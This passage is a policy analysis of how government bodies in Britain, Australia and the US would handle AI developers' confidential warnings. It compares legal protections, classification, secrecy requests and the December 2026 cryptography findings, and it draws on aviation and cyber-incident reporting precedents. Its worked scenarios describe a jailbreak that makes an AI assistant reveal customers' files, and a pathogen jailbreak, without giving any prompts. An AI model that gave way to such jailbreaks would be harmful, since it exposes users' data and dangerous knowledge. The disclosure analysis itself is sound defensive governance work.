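Information flows more freely from the ICO to the NCSC. The ICO may tell the NCSC about incidents at named companies, while the NCSC may give the ICO general assessments of cyber threats and technical advice for its regulatory work. The ICO can therefore draw on the NCSC's experts without seeing any victim's report, and this arrangement would suit the UK institute too.

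The memorandum is not legally binding and would be weak protection on its own. The legal force comes from section 4(2) of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which allows GCHQ to disclose information only where its functions require it or for criminal proceedings. According to the memorandum, giving a victim's information to the ICO without consent may breach this restriction. The restriction also applies to requests from Ofcom or the competition regulator, even though neither is a party to the memorandum.

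The UK institute could sign the same memorandum, but it has no equivalent of section 4(2) to back its promise. A published promise would still make it harder for officials to argue that a developer should have expected a referral, and would strengthen the developer's case if it sued. But a new minister could withdraw the promise, at least for future reports.

Companies also have an incentive to report to the NCSC. The ICO agreed to publicise that it looks favourably on victims of nationally significant incidents who report to the NCSC and work with it, and to consider being more specific about the effect on fines. A law firm's note, Inside Privacy's *ICO encourages organizations to cooperate with NCSC*, singled out possible reductions in fines as likely to interest companies.

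The ICO has since given some credit for this. In October 2025 it fined Capita, an outsourcing company, £14 million over a cyber-attack, down from a proposed £45 million. The mitigating factors it listed included Capita's work with the NCSC, its security improvements and its support for the people affected. It is unclear how much of the £31 million reduction was due to the reporting, so a company's lawyers could not say in advance how much reporting would reduce a fine.

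### Australia's limited use rules

The Australian Parliament (2024) made a similar promise legally binding in the Cyber Security Act 2024. The rules cover information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident to the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the official who leads the government's response to serious incidents. They apply only if the company does business in Australia or is responsible for critical infrastructure there, and the incident affects the company or is likely to.

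For a significant incident, meaning roughly one that threatens national security or social or economic stability, or that seriously concerns the public, the Coordinator may use the information to:

- help the company respond
- coordinate with federal and state bodies that are dealing with the incident
- brief ministers
- reduce serious risks to the country or to critical infrastructure
- support the intelligence agencies
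- help the police pursue the attacker.

This list is broad, and many officials could end up reading the company's report. But the Coordinator must not record, use or disclose the information to investigate the company or enforce the law against it, except for breaches of the rules themselves and criminal offences. The ban on recording stops an official from keeping a note for a future investigation.

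The same limits apply to whoever receives the information next. For example, if the Coordinator briefs a state licensing agency, that agency may not use the briefing against the company. Recipients outside the federal government can face a civil penalty for misusing confidential information, and federal officials can face criminal charges. A companion law, the Australian Parliament's *Intelligence Services and Other Legislation Amendment (Cyber Security) Act 2024* (2024), sets similar rules for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's equivalent of GCHQ.

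According to the official guide, the National Office of Cyber Security's *Limited Use for the National Cyber Security Coordinator* (2026), prosecutors, regulators and private plaintiffs generally cannot use the information as evidence against the company. Officials may pass it on for a criminal investigation of the company, but it is still inadmissible at most criminal trials. Courts generally cannot make the Coordinator's staff testify about it, for example in a class action. The company keeps its legal privilege, and the information is exempt from freedom of information requests.

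The guide also describes the rules as "not a 'safe harbour'", because a company remains liable for what it did and regulators can use their own powers to ask it for the same facts. The rules don't cover reports that certain other laws require, or information that is already lawfully public. A company that sends the same document to a regulator gets no protection for that copy. The protection is weakest after a disaster, because royal commissions and coroners are exempt from the limits on evidence.

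If an incident turns out not to be significant, or not to be a cyber incident at all, the ban on enforcement still protects the company and the list of permitted uses gets shorter. By contrast, the 2015 US Act doesn't protect a finding that falls outside its definitions.

The National Office of Cyber Security's *Your information* also says that the Coordinator's office will always talk to a company before sharing its information with others. The guide has no figures on whether companies have reported more since the rules began, so there is no measure yet of whether the rules make companies less reluctant to report.

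### One finding in both systems

Suppose that on 3 March a developer discovers that a stranger has used a jailbreak to make its AI assistant reveal customers' files. Some of the customers are in Britain and some in Australia. On 5 March the developer sends a full warning, including the prompts and an engineer's note that the team had postponed work on the relevant filter in January. The note would help other developers understand how the gap arose, but a data protection regulator would see it as evidence of negligence.

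| | UK institute | NCSC | Australian Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| May it give the note to the data protection regulator? | Yes, unless its agreement or the law of confidence prevents it | Not without the developer's consent | Not for investigating the developer, unless for a crime |
| Do the same limits apply to the next agency that receives the note? | Only as far as the law of confidence goes | The memorandum makes no provision for it | Yes |
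| Could a regulator use that copy in court against the developer? | Yes, if it obtained it | Yes, if it obtained it | Generally no |
| Could the public obtain the note? | Perhaps in part | No | No |
| Can the regulator demand the developer's own copy? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A developer is about equally well off with the NCSC and the Australian Coordinator if every official behaves well, but the Australian statute makes a difference when something goes wrong. If a careless official in Canberra forwards the developer's note to the privacy regulator, the regulator still can't use that copy in court. If an official in London made a similar mistake, the developer could complain that GCHQ had broken its duty, but the ICO would have the note and no rule in the memorandum would exclude it from evidence. The statute also protects the copy from customers who sue, whereas the memorandum concerns only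 the two bodies that signed it.

Neither system protects the original note in the developer's files. If the breach put customers at risk, the developer would also have to report it to the British regulator, normally within 72 hours, and might have a similar duty in Australia. The developer's lawyers would keep that report short and put the engineer's explanation only in the voluntary warning.

Information about the pathogen jailbreak would get less protection in both countries. If the developer's own testers found the jailbreak and nobody has misused it, there has been no incident. The NCSC's promise covers organisations it is helping because of a cyber incident, and the Australian rules require an incident that "has occurred, is occurring or is imminent". A developer could argue that misuse of a working jailbreak is always imminent, but that argument is weaker for a dangerous capability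 in a model it has not released. Both systems, like the 2015 US Act, therefore work best for information about attacks on a developer.

Australia's rules also suit a group of competitors badly, because they protect only reports made by the affected company or someone acting on its behalf. If Amazon told the Coordinator about a flaw in Anthropic's model, as it told the US Treasury in June, it would probably not be acting for Anthropic, so Anthropic could not count on the ban. A British version for a trust community would therefore have to protect every developer whose model a warning describes, whoever sends the warning.

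## What happens when a finding is classified or kept within one country?

Limits on regulatory use don't help a developer if the government wants to keep the developer's finding secret. US officials generally cannot classify something a developer discovered on its own. But they can classify what they add to it, and in 2026 they often kept AI findings quiet just by asking. Either way, a warning may not reach everyone who needs it.

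### Who can classify a finding?

Most classification in the United States follows Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. It sets four conditions:

- An official with the authority to classify makes the decision.
- The government owns the information, controls it, produced it or had somebody produce it.
- The information concerns one of eight listed subjects.
- The official can describe how its release could damage national security.

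The commerce secretary can classify information up to Secret, the middle of three levels, so the department could classify a finding that CAISI holds without involving anyone else. Employees without this authority must still mark a new document to match any classified source or official classification guide they use.

The listed subjects include cryptology, weapons of mass destruction and scientific matters related to national security. Most findings that would worry a trust community fall under at least one of them, so a developer's main protection is the condition about ownership and control.

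Suppose the developer found the pathogen jailbreak with its own staff and computers. The government doesn't own that finding, and sending CAISI a copy probably doesn't change this. The order defines control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and CAISI didn't originate the jailbreak. Similarly, under the government's security rules for contractors, information that a company develops outside a classified contract can be classified only if it incorporates classified information the company had already received, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. A developer should therefore check whether its agreement with CAISI gives the government any rights in what it reports.

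#### Nuclear weapons information

Nuclear weapons data is restricted without any official having to classify it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, or on producing the material for them, is restricted from the moment it exists unless the government has released it. The definition doesn't require the government to own the data. A model that worked out part of a weapon design from public physics could, in principle, create restricted data on its developer's servers, and the developer might then break the law by sending the transcript to its peers.

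Nobody knows how far this rule applies to private work. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to block the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb whose writer had no access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the question.

### What does classified testing change?

CAISI's May 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments, and such tests produce information that belongs to the government. Suppose CAISI takes the pathogen jailbreak to a classified laboratory, where specialists compare the model's answers with secret knowledge of past weapons programmes and conclude that the fourth step would work. An official can classify that conclusion, although the prompts still belong to the developer.

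A classified briefing could make it harder for the developer to warn anyone. Before the test, its engineers could tell other firms that the developer's own biologists thought the model's answers looked right. After the briefing, a cleared engineer knows the answers are right but has signed a lifelong promise not to reveal what the government said. Urging a rival to fix its model immediately could give the result away, so a cautious lawyer would advise saying nothing. The developer can reduce this problem by warning its peers before the test and keeping a dated record of what it already knew.

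The developer might also learn less about its own product. If the explanation is classified and the developer has too few staff with security clearances, CAISI may be able to report only that the model failed.

Classified testing became more important on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an order on advanced AI. The order directed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications, to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of commercial models, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026). It also invited developers to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before wider release. According to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*, the NSA's director decides which models the policy covers, in collaboration with officials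 from the White House, CISA and the Pentagon.

There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models on published ones, but the rules are secret too. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that only a select group of companies would know how the government vets models. A developer outside that group can't tell what happens to a finding made during vetting, or whether a member that stays silent has been told to or simply has nothing to say.

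### Who would no longer get the warning?

| Possible recipient | Ordinary confidential warning | Classified warning | Warning the government asks firms to keep in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| American engineer with clearance | Yes | Yes, with a need to know | Yes |
| American engineer without clearance | Yes | No | Yes |
| British engineer at a US firm's London office | Yes | Almost never | Probably not |
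| UK institute, if a member | Yes | Only if the US government approves | Not until the US government agrees |
| French developer, if a member | Yes | Very unlikely | Not until the US government agrees |

The US government generally gives security clearances only to its own citizens, and the checks can take months. A company also needs approved rooms and computers to hold classified documents. Google DeepMind, which took part in the Frontier Model Forum's pilot, has its headquarters in London, so the people best placed to fix one of its models might be unable to read a classified US warning about it.

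Giving a few people at each firm security clearances would only partly solve this, because fixing most flaws involves more people than reading the warning does. A cleared engineer can read a secret warning but can't paste it into the company's bug tracker, discuss it with an uncleared colleague who wrote the filter, or explain the change in the code.

The UK institute would be more likely than most foreign members to receive a classified American finding. Britain and the United States have shared secrets for decades, and British officials can hold clearances that the United States recognises. But an American official would still have to approve the release, and the institute couldn't then pass the finding to a developer in Paris.

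### The halt to CAISI's reports

By 10 June 2026, the Trump administration had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, attributes this claim to the Wall Street Journal, which cited several people familiar with the matter.

Stopping publication does not by itself classify the results, so CAISI could still send unclassified findings privately to developers, including foreign ones, if its superiors allowed it. Some developers may have welcomed the halt, because a published report can embarrass the company whose model it describes.

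Smaller developers lost more, because they have no testing agreement with CAISI and public reports were their easiest way to learn from its work. The halt also makes CAISI a less attractive member, because a community would admit it partly for its warnings, and the administration has now shown it can stop a whole category of them without changing any law.

### American agencies first

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Politico first reported the request on 24 September and traced it to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

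A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The policy makes some sense because a model that is good at hacking could find holes in government networks, and every extra copy or account gives thieves another chance to reach it.

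Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had released only to a set of American organisations. It said it was working with the government to include international partners as quickly as possible. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

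On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented.

Seventeen days passed between the two newspaper reports, though the request may have lasted longer. That delay is tolerable for a model that isn't yet on sale, but long for a warning about a jailbreak that criminals already use. If the same policy applied to warnings, an American hospital could protect itself more than two weeks before a British one.

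The request could work without classification because both companies are American, and the government had shown with its export control order in June that it could take their products off the market. A community with members in both countries would need to know what an American firm would do if the US government asked it to exclude the British. A clause in the membership agreement might not settle this, because a firm could decide that breaking the agreement was safer than refusing the White House.

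### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The next case began with disclosures that a trust community would want. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and at OpenAI discovered flaws in the mathematics behind some of the internet's encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three developers, including Google to a lesser extent, told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress on the relevant mathematics than expected. They had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

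The administration then asked them to pause the research. VandeHei writes that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, and that it was unclear whether every company had complied. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. Google's work had stopped in November, and one of the two said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

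The public learned of the findings on 2 December from two federal notices that differed on how serious the threat was. In a joint statement, three agencies, including the NSA, reported no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to the Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). After a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets, the government and the companies coordinated their statements, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026).

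In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies say that they told the government promptly and worked out with officials how much to make public, and when. Both companies now limit who can see the findings and are keeping their methods secret. They don't mention a pause, and they argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests that they weren't content to stop.

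#### Did secrecy hurt other companies?

The statement doesn't name any vulnerable algorithm, so a bank can't work out which of its systems are exposed. It may not need to, because NIST had already approved replacements, known as post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. The useful advice was to switch to them soon, which the government could say without revealing the flaw.

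The pathogen jailbreak has no such replacement, and other developers can't test their models for it without the prompts. Secrecy about most AI findings would therefore do more harm than the cryptography case suggests.

Even in this case, organisations could have responded earlier if they had been told sooner. VandeHei reports that the private discussions had been going on since the summer. Reuters found that Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, sped up their moves to newer encryption after the announcement. None of the reports mentions whether the other members of the Frontier Model Forum heard before the public did.

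#### Would developers report the next one?

The companies told the government about something extremely sensitive, apparently without a legal demand, so the prospect of telling a government clearly doesn't always deter disclosure. Afterwards, they may have lost the freedom to continue the research and to decide whom to tell.

That loss is easier to accept if rivals bear it too. If all three companies paused, none fell behind the others by being honest. Pausing only the firm that reported a finding would punish candour, and the next firm might keep quiet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" for encryption, which he called a special case.

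The NSA is considering firmer rules, which Reuters' sources said could include security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work and a first look for the agency at any significant finding. Reuters couldn't determine whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Cryptology is on the list of subjects officials may classify, but the companies did this work themselves, so the ownership condition would still be an obstacle. A contract or a new law could remove that obstacle.

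In 1978, at the NSA's request, the US government imposed secrecy on a privately developed encryption device that George Davida, a Wisconsin professor, had sought to patent. It withdrew the order after protests. A separate law allows such orders on private patent applications. A group of academics and officials later recommended that cryptographers voluntarily submit their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes but not compel them. That arrangement is much closer than compulsory clearances to what a trust community could accept.

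### Would an agency keep a flaw to exploit it?

A developer may also fear that an agency will keep a weakness secret in order to exploit it. The NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and unrepaired flaws help it break in.

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw in a product or keep it secret. The White House published the process's charter in November 2017. An agency that discovers a flaw the public doesn't know about submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which circulates it to other agencies, including the Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security. They weigh how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how valuable it is for intelligence. If they can't agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If they decide to disclose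 the flaw, they aim to tell the manufacturer within seven working days. They review any decision to keep a flaw secret every year.

The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its own review. The government later reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had apparently kept secret after an earlier review. Neither figure provides much information about the flaws that stay secret, which may well be the most dangerous ones.

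The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years without telling Microsoft. It warned the company after losing control of the tool that exploited the flaw, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. Many computers still lacked the fix when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, criminals used the tool to spread WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals.

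In 2013, documents that Edward Snowden leaked suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in a method for generating random numbers that NIST, CAISI's parent body, had approved as a standard. NIST withdrew its approval the following year. A developer who remembers this could reasonably ask whether NSA staff will see what it tells CAISI.

The process also might not cover a jailbreak. The charter deals with flaws in information systems and excludes some misuse of a product's available features, and talking a model out of its safeguards could be described as such misuse. Confidentiality agreements with companies and foreign partners can also restrict what the government discloses, so a developer's agreement with CAISI might prevent a warning from reaching others even if every agency wanted to send it.

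In a trust community, though, this fear applies mostly to what the government contributes. If a developer has already warned five rivals about a jailbreak, they will fix it, so an intelligence agency gains little by staying quiet. The agency gains more by hiding flaws it found first, especially in a foreign company's model. Developers might then share freely with an institute that they can't fully rely on to warn them.

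The December episode is harder to interpret. The government urged everyone to replace the weak encryption, which doesn't fit a plan to exploit it for years. But an agency that has stored intercepted messages could still try to read them after everyone has switched.

### The case for secrecy

Some findings shouldn't travel far. If the pathogen jailbreak reaches the wrong person, a fix to one company's model won't help with the others, or with instructions that somebody has already copied. The risk grows quickly with the number of recipients. Suppose each person who receives the prompts has a 2% chance of losing them through carelessness or theft. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak among n people is

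1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking a dangerous prompt, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five recipients and about 45% with thirty. The 2% is invented, but a community that sends dangerous prompts to whole teams should expect some of them to leak eventually.

Classification also protects the developer in ways that a promise of confidentiality can't. Officials who leak secrets risk prison, the public can't obtain properly classified records through a freedom of information request, and most of the FTC's lawyers couldn't read the file. Trade secrets would also be safer in a classified channel than in an ordinary government inbox. A company that fears enforcement more than isolation might prefer such a channel, provided it keeps its own copy of the file and the right to use it.

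Secrecy works for less time when others can make the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses separately, so a capable foreign laboratory might soon find them too. While a flaw is kept secret, defenders who don't know about it can't prepare for it.

### The nuclear safeguard of 2025

Officials can sometimes help developers guard against a danger without revealing the secret information behind it. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations that it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons.

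The work had begun in April 2024, when the agency started testing whether Anthropic's models could help somebody build a nuclear weapon. Its experts know which questions should cause alarm, but much of their reasoning is restricted. They therefore wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level low enough to share with Anthropic's engineers. The list helped separate questions about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy.

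Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. It tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial conversations, so it didn't have to give the agency its users' chats. The classifier caught about 95% of the harmful conversations and raised no false alarms, with an overall accuracy of 96%. Real conversations are messier, and news about the Middle East led to some false alarms, which Anthropic reduced by having a model consider related conversations together.

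Anthropic then planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, so that other developers could build similar filters. An engineer in any country could use such a filter without having a security clearance or learning how a bomb works.

The same method would suit some biological and chemical risks, but it is slow. Sixteen months passed between the first tests and the announcement, and a developer facing a working jailbreak can't wait that long. The nuclear agency also had the authority to decide what to release and decades of practice in doing so. CAISI would need somebody else to make that decision, so a community that wanted quick warnings from it would need to know in advance who decides and how long it takes.

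## What do aviation and cybersecurity show about government members?

Aviation and computer security have decades of experience with government bodies that receive sensitive warnings. American pilots and other aviation staff have sent more than 2.3 million reports to NASA, a government agency with no power to punish them. Government teams are ordinary members of the computer security community, yet the main US government exchange has lost about two-thirds of its participants since 2020. Neither field's experience directly measures how much less people disclose when a government receives the information.

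### Why the aviation regulator handed over its programme

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early while approaching Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Investigators learned that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

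The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a confidential reporting programme in May 1975. It promised not to use reports against the people who sent them, and it offered to waive penalties for people who reported promptly, except in cases of crime, accidents, recklessness, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. Reynard, who later directed the programme, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people in aviation still had misgivings about giving such reports to the agency that enforced the rules.

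The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research as well as space research, to take over. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and on 15 April 1976 NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA still pays for.

Pilots evidently didn't object to government as such, since NASA is also part of the government. The powers of CAISI and the UK institute look more like NASA's than the FAA's. But NASA is outside the FAA's parent department, the Department of Transportation, while CAISI is in the same department as the bureau that enforces export controls.

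### How NASA handles a report

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and Reynard's account describe the process:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else involved files a report online or by post. A strip at the top of the form carries the reporter's name and address, and NASA stamps it with the date.
2. Staff look for crimes and accidents, which the programme excludes. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with the names still attached, and tell the reporter.
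3. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert without names to whoever is able to fix it.
4. Analysts combine reports of the same event and choose which ones to study in depth. They may phone the reporter to ask for details.
5. They remove the names of people and companies and anything that identifies the aircraft. They return the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and keep no copy.
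6. The edited account goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for an open one. NASA does not verify the reports, so readers of the database have to treat each one as one person's account.

The regulator makes good use of the edited reports. Between 2014 and 2023 the FAA asked NASA for 58 searches of the database, more than any other organisation. The FAA learns where pilots are getting confused without learning who they are. Because NASA returns the strip and destroys the original, it would have no name to hand over if it were later subpoenaed.

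### What protection does a reporter get?

The first protection covers the report itself. A 1979 regulation bars the FAA from using a report, "or information derived therefrom", in any enforcement action, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA also may not ask NASA who the reporter was. Together these rules keep reports from serving as tips, which is very hard to prevent in the AI case. The FAA may not build an investigation on the report, and it wouldn't know whom to investigate anyway.

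The second protection helps if the FAA discovers the mistake some other way. Suppose a pilot descends below the assigned altitude and a controller notices. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot was unqualified
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
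- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip proves the last point.

The FAA narrowed the original waiver in July 1979 after a dispute over whether reporters should escape penalties at all. Reynard thought keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the programme, because the public also expected effective enforcement. He concluded that a reporting system could conceivably start without a waiver of penalties, but that a ban on using the reports was essential.

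The system excludes accidents, so it mostly protects people who report near misses. An AI version with the same exclusions might cover the pathogen jailbreak as long as nobody had misused it, but it probably wouldn't cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

### Did the move to NASA produce the reports?

The new system received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, which led to 130 alerts, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976). The FAA and others replied to 108 of these alerts and were acting on 70. By 1997 NASA was receiving about 32,000 reports a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). In 2023 it received 106,087.

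No evidence isolates the effect of moving the programme from the FAA to NASA. It is unclear how many reports the FAA received while it ran the programme alone. Aero Crew News' *NASA's ASRS* says that people overwhelmingly did not report to the FAA, but gives no figures. NASA's *ASRS* says the FAA quickly recognised that its enforcement role would discourage reporting. This could equally mean that the FAA foresaw the problem or that it had already seen it happen, and the FAA signed the agreement with NASA only three months after launching its own programme.

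When the host changed, NASA also designed a new process for removing names, and an advisory committee drawn from the industry helped develop the system and promoted it to pilots' unions. *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System* (Finlayson and Ims, 1983) studied the programme for the US nuclear regulator, which was considering copying it. The study found that participants credited both the independent host and the waiver of penalties, and it recommended adopting the two together.

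The FAA offered the waiver from the start in 1975, and pilots were still wary. This suggests, though only weakly, that a promise of leniency from the enforcement agency wasn't enough to reassure them. The FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979, and comparing the number of reports before and after could have shown how much it mattered to people filing reports, but NASA's published chart of monthly reports starts in 1981.

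The growth in reports since then is weak evidence of trust. The number of reports depends partly on air traffic, and it fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's flights. Alerts have grown far more slowly than reports. In the system's first quarter of operation, NASA issued about one alert for every 11 reports. In February 2026 it issued 36 alerts and received 8,846 reports, or about one for every 246. Perhaps the system has fixed the obvious hazards, or NASA has become more selective. But pilots also have a reason to file reports that contain little new information, because filing protects their licences. An AI community that rewarded reporting could end up with similar reports.

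NASA has also worked hard to keep people reporting to its system. It discusses policy changes with the advisory committee before making them. In Reynard's time, everyone who filed a report received a letter of thanks and the latest safety newsletter within days, and sometimes a personal note from the analyst. He expected people to stop reporting if they saw no results. AOPA, a pilots' association, relays the view that trust grew because the rules named NASA as the recipient, rather than just requiring a third party outside the FAA. A developer might likewise prefer a rule that named CAISI to one that let the government choose the recipient later.

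### Government teams among incident responders

Many countries have a national response team, which coordinates the response to computer security incidents and serves as the country's contact for teams abroad. Many of these teams are part of a government, though an independent organisation can run one, as TNO's *Getting started with a national CSIRT* (2021) explains. National teams join FIRST by the same process as company teams. Their usual job is to collect warnings, analyse them and pass them on.

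In 2014, the US national computer security incident response team issued an alert about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Challenges Facing Computer Security Incident Response Teams* (2015), the team prepared its warnings with private companies, the banks' information-sharing group, its Canadian counterpart and the FBI. Working with these partners was sensible in an emergency, but the FBI's involvement might make a company with something to hide reluctant to share information.

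The most relevant research on this worry is *National CSIRTs and Their Role in Computer Security Incident Response* (Morgus, Skierka and colleagues, 2015), published by two think tanks, New America and the Global Public Policy Institute. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 67 people from response teams, security research, police forces and intelligence agencies. It concludes that close ties to police or intelligence agencies may undermine trust in a national incident response team. Domestic companies may fear incriminating themselves, while foreign companies and teams may fear helping another country's spies.

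The study recommends that a national team neither belong to a police or intelligence agency nor report directly to one. The team should pass information to the police through a formal channel, under public rules, with identifying details removed as far as possible. Morgus and colleagues admit that a team separated from the police and intelligence agencies learns less from them, and that outsiders may not believe the team when it says it is independent.

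These conclusions are plausible, but they rest on interviews, mostly with people who worked in the United States and Europe. The study notes a significant lack of data on what makes cooperation between teams effective. It cites reports from November 2015 that the response centre at Carnegie Mellon University had helped the FBI identify Tor users. Some speculated that the centre would lose its reputation as an honest broker. Nobody seems to have measured whether other teams sent it fewer warnings afterwards.

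Some of the study's evidence complicates its advice. It reports a view that a hacked company may go to an intelligence agency first, because spies "could very simply ignore minor illegal acts" that the police are supposed to investigate. Britain's NCSC, which is part of an intelligence agency, can also promise companies firmer confidentiality than the UK institute can. A domestic company that fears prosecution may therefore care most about whether the recipient has to act on what it learns. A foreign company has more reason to worry about the intelligence connection, so no single recipient will suit every member of a community that includes both.

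Companies also keep incidents secret for reasons that have little to do with who receives the reports. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. DigiNotar initially meant to keep the incident from both the public and the authorities. More than a month passed before Google and Mozilla discovered it, after a Gmail user in Iran reported a problem. Morgus and colleagues attribute this kind of secrecy partly to companies' concern for their brands, and rules about police liaison would not remove that concern.

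By the study's standard, the UK institute is reasonably well placed, because it is not part of the police or an intelligence agency and has published its links to both. CAISI's position is less clear, because its staff have reportedly been asked to report informally to a White House office and, according to the study, undisclosed relationships cause distrust when they come to light.

### What happened to the Homeland Security exchange?

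Since 2016, DHS has run Automated Indicator Sharing, an exchange for warnings shared under the 2015 Act. Each participant connects a server that sends and receives warnings, such as the address of a malicious website. Joining is free, and DHS may reveal a company's identity to other agencies only if the company consents.

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general has reviewed the exchange several times, and its 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, gives these figures. The non-federal participants include companies, state and local governments, and foreign partners.

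| Year | Non-federal participants | Federal participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 155 | 33 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 219 | 33 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 223 | 45 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 252 | 52 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 129 | 21 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 117 | 18 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 71 | 17 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 87 | 18 | 10.3 |

Two contributors account for most of the swings in the last column in 2022 and 2024, so the swings are weak evidence that companies in general panicked and then regained confidence.

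Sharing collapsed in 2022 mainly because one federal agency, which had been sharing about 9 million indicators, stopped. The Record reported that the agency stopped over unspecified security concerns. Without that agency, the 2021 total would have been roughly 0.9 million, barely above the 2022 figure. The recovery came from a single cybersecurity company that joined in March 2024 and passed on its customers' data. It supplied 89% of one of the exchange's two main collections and 83% of the other. Without it, the 2024 total would have been around 1.5 million, about 40% more than the previous year, rather than the actual tenfold increase.

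Another reason the volume of indicators is a poor measure of companies' candour is that the exchange mainly distributes indicators from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The number of participants is more informative. Non-federal membership almost halved between 2020 and 2021, although the Act's protections hadn't changed. Legal protection was therefore not enough to keep participants, and they probably didn't leave because of new legal fears. The inspector general mainly blamed CISA, the DHS agency that runs the exchange, for doing too little to recruit and retain members.

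Poor data probably contributed. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* reported that an earlier review found the information shared in 2019 and 2020 was not always good enough to identify and reduce threats. CISA officials later said that participants had trouble finding the indicators relevant to their industry. A company that receives many irrelevant warnings has little reason to stay, even with strong legal protection.

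The reluctance to share that the 2025 review mentions was among federal agencies. Some would share only with the rest of the government, and others didn't want to spend staff time preparing information for outsiders.

The loss of one contributor explains most of the fall in volume, and weak recruitment and poor data are the best available explanations for the fall in membership. Fear among companies may also have contributed, but the review was unlikely to detect it. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied. All ten were private organisations, and the review reports that they found the exchange useful. The sample did not include companies that had left or whose lawyers had advised them never to join.

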